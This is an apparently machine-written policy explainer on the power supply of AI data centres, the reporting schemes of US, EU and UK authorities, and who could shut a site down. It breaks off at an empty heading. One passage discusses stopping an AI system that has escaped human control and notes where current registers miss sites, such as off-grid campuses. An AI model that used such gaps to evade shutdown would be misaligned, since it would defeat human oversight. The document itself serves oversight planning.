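# What governments know about AI data centres and their power supply, and who can shut them down

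## How is an AI data centre powered, and why would a government need to know?

An AI data centre is a building or campus of servers used mainly to train AI models or run them for users. It is among the largest electricity customers a grid is likely to have. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks these sites through satellite images, permits and company statements, listed 96 of them in late 2026, with a combined capacity of 19.6 gigawatts. New York City's peak demand is about 11 gigawatts. The largest site on the list is an Amazon campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, that serves the AI developer Anthropic. Its computing equipment alone draws a little over 1 gigawatt.

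Much of the public argument about AI data centres concerns electricity prices, water and the long queues for a grid connection. A government concerned with security would also want to know where the sites are, what supplies their power, how long they could run without outside supplies, and who could turn one off. The answers depend on how electricity reaches the building and who handles it along the way.

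### From the power line to the chip

A high-voltage line carries power to a large site's substation, which is usually on the site itself, where transformers lower the voltage. The power then passes through switchgear (the breakers that connect or isolate each part of the site), batteries, and distribution units on each floor or row before reaching the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. *EasyRider* (2026), an engineering paper on power swings in AI training, describes how the voltage falls along this chain, from 13,800 volts at the utility's connection to about one volt at the processor. Somebody could stop part of the site at any of the breakers along the way, and those further down the chain control smaller parts.

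The batteries belong to the uninterruptible power supply, or UPS. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026), a review of energy storage, describes it as a battery between two converters, one turning the grid's alternating current into direct current and the other turning it back. When the grid voltage fails or sags, the battery takes over within about a fiftieth of a second. It powers the servers while the backup generators start, which takes diesel engines 10 to 30 seconds, according to IEEE's *Data Center Power*. The generators normally feed the switchgear upstream of the batteries, so their power then follows the same route to the racks as grid power, for as long as the fuel lasts.

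The cooling equipment has its own branch of the power supply. A standard rack of Nvidia's GB200 generation holds 72 chips in a cabinet a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid runs through metal plates mounted on the chips and carries the heat to water, which releases it outdoors through chillers or cooling towers. If a site loses its chillers, it soon has to reduce or stop its computing, even if the servers still have power.

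Many new sites also have their own power plants, on or beside the site, that supply them directly instead of through the public grid. This is called behind-the-meter generation, and most of it burns natural gas. A legal briefing on Mondaq gives the example of a 500 MW data centre with 450 MW of dedicated generation, which relies on the grid for only 50 MW. A utility that looked only at its own meter would think the site was a tenth of its actual size. If the utility disconnected the site from the grid, nine-tenths of its power supply could still be running.

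The Stargate campus at Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, draws power from both the grid and on-site generators. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists a 200 MW substation, a later 1,000 MW substation, and a gas turbine plant beside the buildings.

### Megawatts and chips

A megawatt (MW) is a million watts. It measures the rate at which a site uses electricity, so a site that draws 100 MW for an hour uses 100 megawatt-hours. The IT load is the power that the computing equipment draws. The facility load adds cooling, lighting and the losses in transformers and batteries. Engineers call the facility load divided by the IT load power usage effectiveness (PUE), and normally average it over a year. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a PUE at full load of 1.2 for the efficient sites of companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other sites.

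Dividing the site's power by the power needed per chip then gives an estimate of the number of chips. The chart in *AI Data Center Infrastructure* (2026), a market note from the bank MUFG, gives a rated power of 1,200 watts for Nvidia's B200 chip. To account for other equipment, Epoch AI estimates multipliers of 1.53 for the rest of the server, 1.14 for network switches and other machines outside it, and 1.4 for the facility, which combine to 2.44. Each chip therefore needs about 2.9 kilowatts of the site's power, and a facility load of 100 MW supports roughly 34,000 chips. If the 100 MW is the IT load, the facility multiplier doesn't apply and the answer is about 48,000. A public register that listed "100 MW" without specifying which load it meant would leave the chip count uncertain by about 40 per cent.

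Epoch AI estimates that each building at Abilene has an IT load of 103 MW and a facility load of 147 MW. The first building has about 50,000 chips, so its facility load is again 2.9 kilowatts a chip. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI's six sources for the facility load ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building. The IT load is more certain, because Oracle, which owns the chips, told investors in September 2026 that six buildings came to 618 MW, exactly six times 103.

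The count also depends on the chip generation. The table uses the factor of 2.44 for the newer chips. For the older H100, it multiplies 1.82, which Epoch AI took from the specifications of that chip's server, by 1.4 for the facility. The Rubin row is the least certain because its overhead figure comes from an earlier design.

| Nvidia chip | Rated power (watts) | Facility power per chip (kilowatts) | Chips on a 100 MW facility load |
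|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 | 1.8 | 56,000 |
| B200 | 1,200 | 2.9 | 34,000 |
| B300 | 1,400 | 3.4 | 29,000 |
| Rubin | 2,300 | 5.6 | 18,000 |

A site with fewer chips does not necessarily have less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the first Abilene building has the computing power of 127,000 H100s, or about 86,000 for each 100 MW of facility load, which is about 50 per cent more than a site using actual H100s would have. A site's capacity in megawatts is therefore a fair guide to its importance but only a rough guide to its computing power. Average consumption is usually 60 to 80 per cent of that capacity, because some machines are idle or under repair.

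### What a site is for, and who runs it

The pattern of an AI data centre's electricity demand depends on whether it is building a model (training) or running a finished one for users (inference). In training, thousands of chips perform the same calculation in step on different data, and at intervals they save a checkpoint, a copy of the unfinished model from which work can resume. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), a cost study of off-grid supply, describes training demand as flat from hour to hour, although the power drawn by individual machines swings by thousands of watts within milliseconds, all at the same time. *Comparison of Open-Source PSCAD EMT Models for Large-Scale AI Data Centers* (2026) also describes abrupt swings across the whole facility when a training run saves a checkpoint; inference load varies with the number, length and difficulty of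 requests.

They also differ in how much is lost when power is interrupted. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing value of a megawatt-hour spent on interruptible work such as pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, is less than a tenth of its value in on-demand work under a service contract. A training run can restart from its last checkpoint after losing power, but a service fails its users immediately unless the operator moves their requests to another site. Moving them is often feasible because the distance adds very little delay compared with the time a model takes to answer. A site can do both kinds of work, and the mix can change without any alteration to the building.

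Several firms usually share the work of running a site. At the Abilene campus, for example, according to the entry *OpenAI* in the industry directory Baxtel, Lancium owns the land, the data-centre developer Crusoe built the eight buildings and leases them to Oracle, Oracle runs the capacity for OpenAI, and AEP Texas is the utility.

OpenAI, the model developer, knows which model is running and for what purpose, and it can use software to halt a training run or withdraw a model from users without cutting the power. Oracle, the cloud company, owns the chips and rents out computing. It can tell which customer has which machines and how heavily they are being used, and it can revoke access or shut servers down, but it does not necessarily know what a customer's program does.

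Crusoe's position resembles that of a colocation owner, a landlord who rents space and power to firms that run their own machines. Such a landlord knows the wiring, the batteries, the generators and how many megawatts each lease covers. It can cut power to a hall or a building, but ordinarily can't see what the machines inside are computing. The tenant at Abilene is a cloud company, while in other places it is the AI developer itself. The utility knows the connection and the meter reading. It can disconnect the line, but that doesn't shut off on-site turbines and batteries.

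Shared sites complicate this further. Lockwood, who keeps a public list of AI data centres, describes a 394 MW site in Denton, Texas, where the owner, Core Scientific, leases at least 70 MW to the cloud company CoreWeave. Cutting power to the whole site to stop a customer using that 70 MW would also cut off whatever was running on the rest. Tenants can also change. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI dropped a planned expansion at Abilene and that Microsoft took up the adjacent site with Crusoe. The contracts that set out who uses which machines are often secret.

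### Three security reasons for wanting the information

A government may want to protect AI data centres, keep the grid stable, or be able to stop a dangerous computation. Data that serve one of these purposes can be nearly useless for another.

To protect data centres from attack, a government needs to know where they are and who depends on them, and has little use for the number of chips inside. After the US-Israeli offensive against Iran began in late February 2026, drones struck three data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. TechTarget's *Middle East AWS attack highlights data center vulnerabilities* lists structural damage, power failures, fire, and water damage from the fire-suppression systems; nearly 60 online services went down. Six months later, Amazon was telling clients to leave the sites and gave no date for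 recovery, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. A ministry preparing for such an attack needs each site's exact position, its weak points, such as reliance on a single substation, and a list of the banks, hospitals and public offices that depend on it and have no copy of their systems elsewhere.

How a data centre's equipment is set matters more to the grid than who its tenants are. On 10 July 2024, lightning in Northern Virginia caused a transmission fault lasting less than a tenth of a second. Protection equipment in dozens of data centres treated the dip in voltage as an outage and switched the servers to backup power, removing about 1,500 MW of demand from the grid, according to the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory. Supply and demand on a grid have to match at every moment, so a sudden loss of demand can disrupt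 it much as the loss of a power station does. In the summer of 2026, more than 3,000 MW of demand dropped off in the same state after a transmission line went out of service. tEDmag's *Massive Data Center Power Disconnect Rattles Electric Grid*, relaying Reuters, says PJM, the country's largest grid operator, took about ten minutes to restore normal conditions.

To foresee such an event, an engineer has to know at what voltage and after what delay each site will disconnect, and when it will come back. In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, issued an alert after finding that companies on the grid generally lacked adequate procedures for such sites. The alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), urges but does not require grid planners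 to collect uninterruptible power supply (UPS) configurations, relay settings, the fastest rate at which demand can rise or fall, details of on-site generation, and the share of a site devoted to training, inference or other uses. Idaho National Laboratory's *Digital Assurance for Large Load Growth* (2026) similarly finds that operators have no assured way to monitor large loads digitally or to control them.

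To stop a dangerous computation, an official would need facts that neither of these files would contain. The case that worries AI researchers most is loss of control, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system. If such a system were running on rented machines in one hall of a shared campus, the official would have to find out who owned the machines, which customer's account was paying for them, whether copies were running elsewhere, and who could shut them down that night. Even NERC's list, which covers whether a site trains models, does not cover whose models they are. If the official tried to cut the power line instead, any immediate effect would depend on the site's batteries and on-site plant.

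*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on interrupting AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves), argues that an emergency order should name the activity to be stopped and disturb other users as little as possible. It proposes sending these orders to computing providers, the services that host models, and the gateways that carry an agent's requests to its tools, because no single party controls every place where the stop has to happen. An order that precise is possible only if somebody has worked out before the emergency which party controls which place.

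Energy, security and emergency bodies all have a stake in how AI data centres are powered. In the United States, the energy bodies include the Department of Energy and its statistics agency, the Energy Information Administration; the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale markets and oversees NERC; and the state utility commissions. NERC and regional grid operators such as PJM are not government departments but work closely with these bodies. Security bodies include defence ministries, intelligence services and the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure and cyber security. Emergency bodies range from national disaster agencies to the local fire service. The energy bodies deal with data centres most regularly, but mainly through the utility and the owner of the site. They have much less occasion to talk to the developer, who is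 best placed to know what the machines are computing.

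## What do US authorities know about data centres and their power?

US authorities have no complete list of the country's data centres and no measured figure for how much electricity the centres use. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), which would normally produce such a figure, states that no source measures data centres' consumption comprehensively, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). Utilities report their sales to EIA every year, but only by broad class of customer. The classes are usually residential, commercial, industrial and transportation, according to Grist's *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring*, so a data centre's consumption is counted in the same total as that of other businesses.

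Grist reports that outside researchers, led by a Harvard team, catalogued 403 hyperscale data centres (warehouse-sized sites) from their locations and building footprints, and estimated that they use about 82 terawatt-hours a year, or 2 per cent of US electricity. The 142 sites in Virginia accounted for about 15 per cent of the state's electricity sales. Dominion Energy, the largest seller there, estimated that data centres bought 28 per cent of what its Virginia subsidiary sold last year. The first percentage is a share of the whole state's sales and the second is a share of one company's, so they aren't directly comparable. But the researchers' figure is probably too low, because they counted only hyperscale sites that they could verify.

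### What power companies already report

Utilities, power producers and transmission owners must file Form EIA-861 by 30 April each year. The civil penalty for not filing is up to $13,273 a day, according to EIA's instructions. The form covers a company's generation, purchases, peak demand, sales and number of customers. Companies report sales as totals, so even a data centre campus that draws 1,000 MW has no entry of its own.

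Congress may have changed this with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, an infrastructure permitting bill that would direct EIA to measure data centres' electricity use explicitly. *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), from the Taiwanese business outlet 商傳媒, reports that Congress passed the bill on 1 December 2026 and that EIA would have to add computing sites to Form 861. The article is a digest of foreign news coverage and mentions no presidential signature, so it is safer to treat the change as pending. If EIA carried it out by simply adding data centres as another class of customer, the result would be a total for each utility in each state, not a list of sites.

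Form EIA-860 is more useful for finding on-site power plants. Operators have to file it each year for any generating plant of 1 MW or more if the plant, or the facility around it, can draw power from the grid or deliver power to it. Batteries count as generators. EIA's instructions require the plant's address, coordinates and connection voltage, and the names of the gas pipelines or gas utility that supply it. Operators also have to report planned gas plants up to five years before they open, so the form can give early notice of a turbine plant beside a new data centre campus.

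Operators report on the form whether a plant stores gas on site but not how much, so officials can't use it to work out how long the plant could run if the pipeline failed. The form also may not link the plant to a data centre. The operator gives an industry code for the plant's main purpose, and a company that generates electricity for sale will generally use the code for utilities. A gas plant that a separate power company built to supply one AI campus could therefore look like any other power station.

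It is less clear whether backup diesel generators must be reported on Form 860. The instructions include plants on standby, so read literally they seem to cover a large bank of these generators at a grid-connected data centre. They exempt auxiliary generators that a plant uses only for maintenance or to restart itself after a blackout, but a data centre's generators have a somewhat different purpose. In any case, the form covers machines that make electricity, so an official would learn little from it about the computers that use that electricity.

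### EIA's surveys of data centres

EIA can also question consumers under the Federal Energy Administration Act of 1974, which obliges anyone engaged in "major energy consumption" to supply the data the agency requires. The letter from Senator Warren's office urging a data-centre survey relies on that Act. EIA's *Survey Forms* lists a precedent under the same Act, a mandatory quarterly survey of factories, institutions and commercial sites that burn more than 1,000 short tons of coal a year.

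The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has been preparing for a data-centre survey for some time. Its *2018 CBECS Data Center Pilot Results* (2021) reports on a trial attached to its survey of commercial buildings. In 2024 it began a survey of cryptocurrency miners, who also run large numbers of computers. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency that wants to ask ten or more people or firms the same questions normally has to publish a notice, take comments and get approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. EIA used emergency authority to move faster. Reuters reported that EIA halted the survey after mining interests sued, claiming that it was rushed and invasive.

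EIA's next attempt was slower and voluntary. On 25 March 2026, EIA (2026) announced three pilot studies, with online questionnaires in Texas and Washington state and interviews in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It had identified 196 companies operating data centres in those areas and asked each to report on at least one site. Because companies could leave out their other sites, the pilots could not produce a map or a total.

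The surveys were a way to test questions. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren on 9 April, EIA (2026) listed the topics as on-site generation, annual electricity consumption, the type of data centre, its age and floor area, power usage effectiveness, servers and cooling. Each company received only some of the questions. Tristan Abbey, who heads EIA, told Reuters that the first questions would cover whether a site has backup power and what fuel it uses. Those answers would help show how long a site can run on backup power, but that also depends on how much fuel its tanks hold, how fast the engines burn it and whether a supplier can deliver more.

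In the letter, Abbey promised a second round of pilots in at least three more states, with both rounds complete by 30 September. Voltgrid News had found no published results by late November.

On 27 November 2026 EIA proposed a national survey called the Data Center Energy Consumption Survey (Form EIA-872). It would cover every data centre with an IT design capacity of at least 1 MW, enough for about 480 of Nvidia's B200 chips. EIA expects 1,400 respondents, each filing once a year. A data centre can be a whole building or a separate part of one, including its cooling and backup batteries. According to 商傳媒, a campus whose buildings share power and cooling would also have to report. EIA is accepting comments until 26 January 2027. It plans to run the survey later in 2027, collecting data for 2026, and to publish only aggregate figures.

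According to Voltgrid News, the notice doesn't list the questions and refers only generally to energy consumption and to physical and operational characteristics. EIA estimates that respondents will spend a total of 12,200 hours on the questionnaire, or about 8.7 hours each. It estimates 16 hours for Form 860 and 13.4 for Form 861, so the new questionnaire is probably shorter than either. It is unclear whether EIA will ask about batteries, fuel stocks or on-site turbines, although the pilots suggest it will ask about some of them.

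The notice also leaves open whether companies would have to answer. In an April letter, Abbey described the pilots as a step towards a mandatory national survey, and the 1974 Act gives EIA the power to require one. EIA will therefore probably make filing mandatory. If the survey is voluntary, owners who would prefer not to be found are the least likely to answer.

Even a mandatory survey would be a poor guide in an emergency, because Form EIA-872, as proposed, is annual. A site that opened in January 2027 might not appear until the 2028 survey, and tenants and chips can change between surveys. For coal, EIA keeps standby forms that it can activate during a shortage to collect figures every week.

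### Grid reliability rules

The grid regulators want to know how the largest data centres behave electrically. Once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves a reliability standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the companies it covers must comply or face penalties. NERC keeps a register of these companies, which have traditionally been businesses that generate, carry or distribute power. That is why NERC's alert of May 2026 urged grid planners to collect data from data centres and did not address the data centres themselves.

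That may soon change. FERC issued an order on computational loads on 16 July 2026, and NERC filed proposed standards for them in November. According to 商傳媒, the standards would apply to data centres with a load of at least 50 MW and a supply voltage above 100 kilovolts (kV). The owners and operators of these sites would have to register, so NERC could for the first time place duties on them directly instead of relying on what they told their utility.

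Both thresholds would leave out large sites. A data centre with a load just under 50 MW could hold about 17,000 B200 chips, with roughly the computing power of 43,000 of the older H100s. A 60 MW site would also be left out if its utility supplied it at 69 kV, a common voltage for regional lines. The thresholds are reasonable for NERC's purpose, because the sudden loss of one such site is unlikely to disturb a large regional grid, but they would be poor for a register of places where somebody could train an AI model.

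A NERC questionnaire for data centres, which the utility AEP Ohio posts with its tariffs, gives a good idea of what grid engineers want to know. Some questions cover how far the voltage has to fall, and for how long, before the servers disconnect from the grid and switch to their batteries. Others cover the type of cooling equipment and whether its motors connect directly to the supply or through electronic drives. The type of connection matters because a directly connected motor slows down when the voltage dips and then draws extra current as it recovers, which can hold down the voltage for everybody nearby, whereas an electronic drive may switch off.

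The answers would also help an official who wanted to stop a computation, because they show how the servers respond when the outside supply fails, but they would not identify the tenants.

### Regional registers

PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, has gone further than the national bodies in listing individual customers. FERC refused PJM's rules for curtailing large customers but has approved its Large Load Registry, which dates from October 2026. Utilities must report customers with a load of 50 MW or more to the registry, according to 商傳媒. Because utilities do the reporting, PJM does not depend on a data centre's willingness to answer.

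The registry matters as much for planned sites as for working ones. A developer may ask several utilities for a connection and build in only one place, so adding up the requests overstates future demand. The Department of Energy told FERC that continuously tracking whether projects enter service or are delayed, reduced or cancelled could help charge the cost of new power plants to the customers responsible (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). The department was concerned with electricity bills, but a security agency could use the same tracking to see which announced campuses exist.

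Texas, which has its own law on large loads, carried out the most detailed inquiry. Governor Greg Abbott directed the state's grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), to audit data centres. ERCOT sent more than 250 questions to over 400 projects, and 95 per cent of them responded, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Topics included electricity, water, noise, tax breaks and the resources each project would need. ERCOT planned to present its findings to the state's utility commission on 17 December, and will release a developer's individual answers only if the developer agrees.

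The high response rate is encouraging for EIA, because Texas had previously struggled to get information about these projects' water use. But the governor had ordered the audit, at a time when state politicians were proposing restrictions on data centres and the companies had reason to appear cooperative. ERCOT's audit is also a one-off, so a file completed in December 2026 will become less accurate as sites open or change hands.

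### The computing reports that ended in 2025

For a little over a year, federal policy was to collect information about computing power directly. In Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, President Biden told the Department of Commerce to require reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. The reports had to disclose the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. Until Commerce set another threshold, a cluster qualified if its machines were in one data centre, had network links of more than 100 gigabits a second, and could in theory perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second for AI training.

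An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so the threshold was equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. At 1.8 kilowatts a chip, a facility with that many would draw roughly 180 MW. About 40,000 of the newer B200s have the same computing power but need only about 115 MW. A threshold in megawatts would therefore have to fall with each generation of chips to cover the same amount of computing. The order's threshold did not depend on how efficient the chips were or whether the cluster had a grid connection.

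The order also required reports from companies developing or planning to develop the most powerful general-purpose models. Those reports had to cover training activities, safety test results, and who owned and possessed the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule that would have required both kinds of report on a regular schedule. It had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

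A pending bill, H.R. 9183, the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, would again single out AI sites. It covers any facility, or connected group of facilities, that houses equipment for AI training, inference or deployment and has a peak load or rated capacity above 50 MW. Operators would have to report each year to the Environmental Protection Agency, which could fine them for reports more than six months late, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The reports would cover environmental impacts but not computing power. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

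### Four invented sites

The four AI data centres below are hypothetical sites in PJM's territory. Their sizes are IT loads, and their chip counts are based on every site using B200s.

The smallest is a 0.8 MW room in an office building, with about 380 chips in five or six racks. With cooling and losses it might draw 1.1 MW from the grid, but it would be exempt from Form EIA-872 because EIA's threshold applies to IT capacity. The room is too small to train a leading model but could run a large one for users.

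The second is a 20 MW hall, with about 9,600 chips, that an AI company rents from a colocation owner. EIA's survey would cover it, but EIA would have to decide whether the landlord or the tenant should file. The hall is too small for NERC's standards or PJM's registry. If it were part of a campus that crossed their thresholds, both would cover the campus, but an official could not learn anything about the hall from a single figure for the whole campus.

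A 200 MW campus on a 230 kV line, with about 96,000 chips and some of its own gas turbines, is large enough to be covered by EIA's survey, NERC's standards and PJM's registry. Its turbines should also be reported on Form 860. An official who could combine these records would know where the campus is, how it connects to the grid, what generates its power and how it responds when voltage dips.

The largest site is a 500 MW campus with about 240,000 chips, which runs entirely on its own gas plant and has no grid connection. No utility supplies it, so no utility reports it to PJM. NERC's standards apply to the shared grid, which the campus is not part of. Its power plant is far above Form 860's size threshold but is exempt because it is not connected to the grid. Only EIA's proposed survey would cover the site, because its threshold depends on the computing equipment rather than the grid connection.

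| Site | Form EIA-860 (in force) | PJM registry (in force) | Form EIA-872 (proposed) | NERC standards (proposed) | Cluster reports (ended 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 MW room | Perhaps, for backup generators | No | No | No | No |
| 20 MW leased hall | Perhaps, for backup generators | No | Yes | No | No |
| 200 MW campus, 230 kV | Yes, for its turbines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if networked as one cluster |
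| 500 MW campus, off-grid | No | No | Yes | No | Yes, if networked as one cluster |

In December 2026, the largest of the four would not appear in any of the power records already in force. The energy authorities would know the least about it and would also find it the hardest to stop, because it has no power line to disconnect.

### Which model runs where

None of these schemes is designed to show which AI model runs at which site. Forms 860 and 861 cover power plants and electricity sales, NERC's questionnaire covers voltage, motors and batteries, and PJM's registry lists large customers. EIA's pilots came a little closer with their questions about servers and the type of data centre, but the answers do not show whose programs the servers are running.

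The closest approach to identifying the model or developer at a site is the split between training and inference, which NERC's May alert urges grid planners to collect. *Information is Power* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that EIA collect mandatory reports that would also distinguish training from inference, and would separate the electricity used for computing equipment, cooling and power delivery. Researchers could then improve on estimates of the energy per query to a language model, which currently range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours. But a site that reported 70 per cent training would still not have named the model or the developer.

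The 2023 executive order came closest to giving the US government a record of which models were being trained where. It required cluster owners to report where the computing power was and developers to report what they were training, but it did not explicitly require either to match a model to a building. On a rented cluster, the two reports would have come from different companies, and the Commerce Department would have had to connect them.

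An official can sometimes infer whose models a data centre runs without a form. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle serves Anthropic, so the models there are presumably Anthropic's, and a record of the site's power would at least indicate the scale of the hardware they run on. The inference is much weaker for a cloud company's site with hundreds of customers. Even at New Carlisle, the official would have to ask Anthropic which model was running at a given time.

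## What do other governments know?

The European Union requires individual data centres to report every year, which the United States does not. Britain is close to passing a law that would give a regulator a list of the country's larger sites. Australia keeps a confidential register of sites that matter to government and essential services, and China counts computing capacity as part of state planning. Schemes meant to save energy collect many figures about power, while those meant to keep services running through attacks and accidents collect mainly names, addresses and contacts, at least to begin with.

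### The European Union's energy database

Data centres in the EU with at least 500 kilowatts (kW) of installed computing equipment must report once a year to a European database, unless they serve only defence or civil protection. That much power could run about 240 of Nvidia's B200 chips, and is half the threshold EIA has proposed for its American survey. The Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 created the reporting requirement, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the details. The first reports were due in September 2024, and since 2025 the deadline has been 15 May for the previous calendar year's figures.

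The regulation requires the operator of the building to report even where tenants own the machines. EIA has left open who would report in that case. The regulation also covers sites without a grid connection, as EIA's proposed survey would, so the hypothetical 500 MW off-grid campus would have to report if it were in Spain or Poland.

The threshold can miss sites that are still filling up, because installed power means the combined nominal demand of the machines already in the building. Operators may use the building's rated capacity only if they can't work out that figure. A hall wired for 20 MW that so far holds 0.4 MW of servers would fall below the threshold.

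Operators report the site's type, the month it opened, and the names and contact details of its owner and operator. They give its location only as the code of the local administrative area, roughly a municipality, which is too broad to lead an inspector to the site. They also report yearly figures for electricity, water, waste heat and renewable energy, along with floor area, data traffic and installed IT power.

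Operators also have to report the capacity of their servers, but this figure is a poor guide to AI computing power. It comes from a standard efficiency test built around general-purpose processors, and the regulation lets operators look up values by processor part number, while AI systems do most of their work on separate accelerators. Reporting it is compulsory only for servers installed since the regulation took effect in 2024.

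The database also would not identify the tenants. A colocation owner may need its customers' figures to complete the report, and the regulation lets it collect them through an anonymous internal system. The European Commission wanted to know how efficiently the building used energy, which didn't require knowing whose machines were inside.

The Commission can read every report, and each member state can read those from its own territory. Both must keep the details of individual sites confidential. The public sees totals and averages for each country and for the EU, with sites grouped by size. The top group covers every site above 10 MW, so a 12 MW hall is counted with a 1,000 MW campus.

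These public figures include the number of data centres that reported but not the number that should have, so they do not by themselves show what share complied. Calculating that share would require a separate count of the sites above 500 kW, which a register is supposed to supply.

Germany's national register covers smaller sites. The Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 created it and set the threshold at 300 kW of connected load. German operators also use the register to report to the European database.

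More of the European data may become public. A draft labelling scheme from the European Commission (2026) would grade data centres much as the EU grades refrigerators, and each label would show the site's name, type, operator and location. If the Commission adopted it in that form, anyone could compile a basic list of data centres from the labels, though the electrical details would stay confidential.

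### The EU's security registry

The EU also registers data-centre companies for security purposes, under its 2022 cyber security directive, NIS2. Companies must register if they have at least 50 staff, or if their turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million. They give their name, the addresses of their legal establishments, contact details, the countries they serve and their ranges of internet addresses. National authorities hold this information and pass most of it to ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency.

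The threshold applies to the company rather than the site, and the registry lists the addresses of legal establishments, which may be offices. The directive also leaves out data centres that a company runs only for its own purposes. An official could use the registry to find whom to call at a colocation company at night, but would have to ask that person where the data halls were and how much power they drew.

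### Britain's pending register

In September 2024 the British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, alongside water, energy and the emergency services. This made the sector a priority for government support but did not create a register of data centres. *Data centres*, a UK government policy paper updated in March 2026, acknowledged that the sector still had no minimum requirements for cyber security or resilience.

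British officials do have estimates. *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for members of Parliament, puts the country's capacity at about 2 gigawatts and the sector's share of national electricity consumption at about 2.5 per cent. It also notes that data centres have no industrial classification of their own in the UK, which makes their economic weight hard to measure.

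The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would create the missing register. According to the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* page, the government introduced it in November 2025, the Commons passed it on 16 June 2026, and a Lords committee began detailed work on it in September. Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* says it has since reached report stage in the Lords, which leaves a third reading there and the Commons' consideration of any changes. As of December 2026, the data-centre duties are best treated as proposals, because even after royal assent they would not apply until ministers brought them into force through secondary legislation.

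The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cover data centres with a rated IT load of at least 1 MW, or at least 10 MW if they serve only their owner's IT needs. 10 MW is enough to power about 4,800 B200 chips. A minister told the Bill's committee that the government had set the thresholds to cover the sites whose disruption would do the most harm while sparing smaller operators (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate*, 2026).

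That reasoning suits a regulator worried about hospitals and banks. In July 2022, two data centres serving a National Health Service trust failed in a heatwave, taking down most of the clinical systems at three hospitals. The enterprise exemption makes less sense for AI, because a company could train models on several thousand chips in its own data centre, and nobody else would be affected if that data centre failed. It is also debatable whether a developer that sells access to its models is meeting only its own IT needs. If it isn't, the 1 MW threshold would apply.

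Operators would have three months from their designation under the new rules to notify Ofcom, the communications regulator, which would keep the list. At first they would give only a name, an address, contact details and nominated representatives, and would have to report significant changes. The UK Government paper does not include megawatts, generators, fuel or tenants in this initial information. Ministers could add further categories of information later.

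Ofcom would be able to find out much more by sending an operator an information notice, entering and inspecting its premises, or interviewing its staff, and it could fine an operator that failed to comply. The Bill's definition of a data-centre service includes the electricity supply, so Ofcom should be able to ask about batteries and generators. Operators would also have to report significant incidents, including near misses. An operator whose site nearly lost its backup power might therefore have to tell Ofcom, although secondary legislation will define what counts as significant.

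According to the policy paper, ten operators control two-thirds of live capacity, so Ofcom could quickly cover about 1.3 of the UK's 2 gigawatts with ten well-drafted notices. Data centres that the intelligence agencies run, or that handle secret government data, would be exempt.

A dispute over cloud companies matters more for AI. Existing regulations cover cloud computing services, and Microsoft wants the Bill to exclude data centres that exist to run a service regulated elsewhere, to avoid duplicate duties, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. But a broad exclusion could leave some of the largest AI sites off Ofcom's list of buildings, with only the company's cloud service regulated.

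Ministers were still adjusting the Bill in the autumn. On 12 October the government said it would look at how to identify and report near misses involving AI, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). A week later it tabled an amendment meant to help it understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen, as Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports. Reports of near misses and incidents could show officials what an AI system had done, which a list of buildings cannot. Peers have also debated an AI "kill switch", which the government resisted.

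The government is offering some developers a reason to volunteer information. On 28 October it published a Data Centre Covenant, which offers data centres it judges "strategic" help towards a faster grid connection if they meet five tests. The security test includes sharing information with the government and the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026). Clark and colleagues add that "exceptionally strategic" sites may use on-site generation, such as gas turbines, while they wait for a connection.

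Officials should learn a lot from this about new campuses whose developers urgently need power. It offers much less to the owner of a working site that is already connected. The government has also not decided what "strategic" means.

### Australia's confidential register

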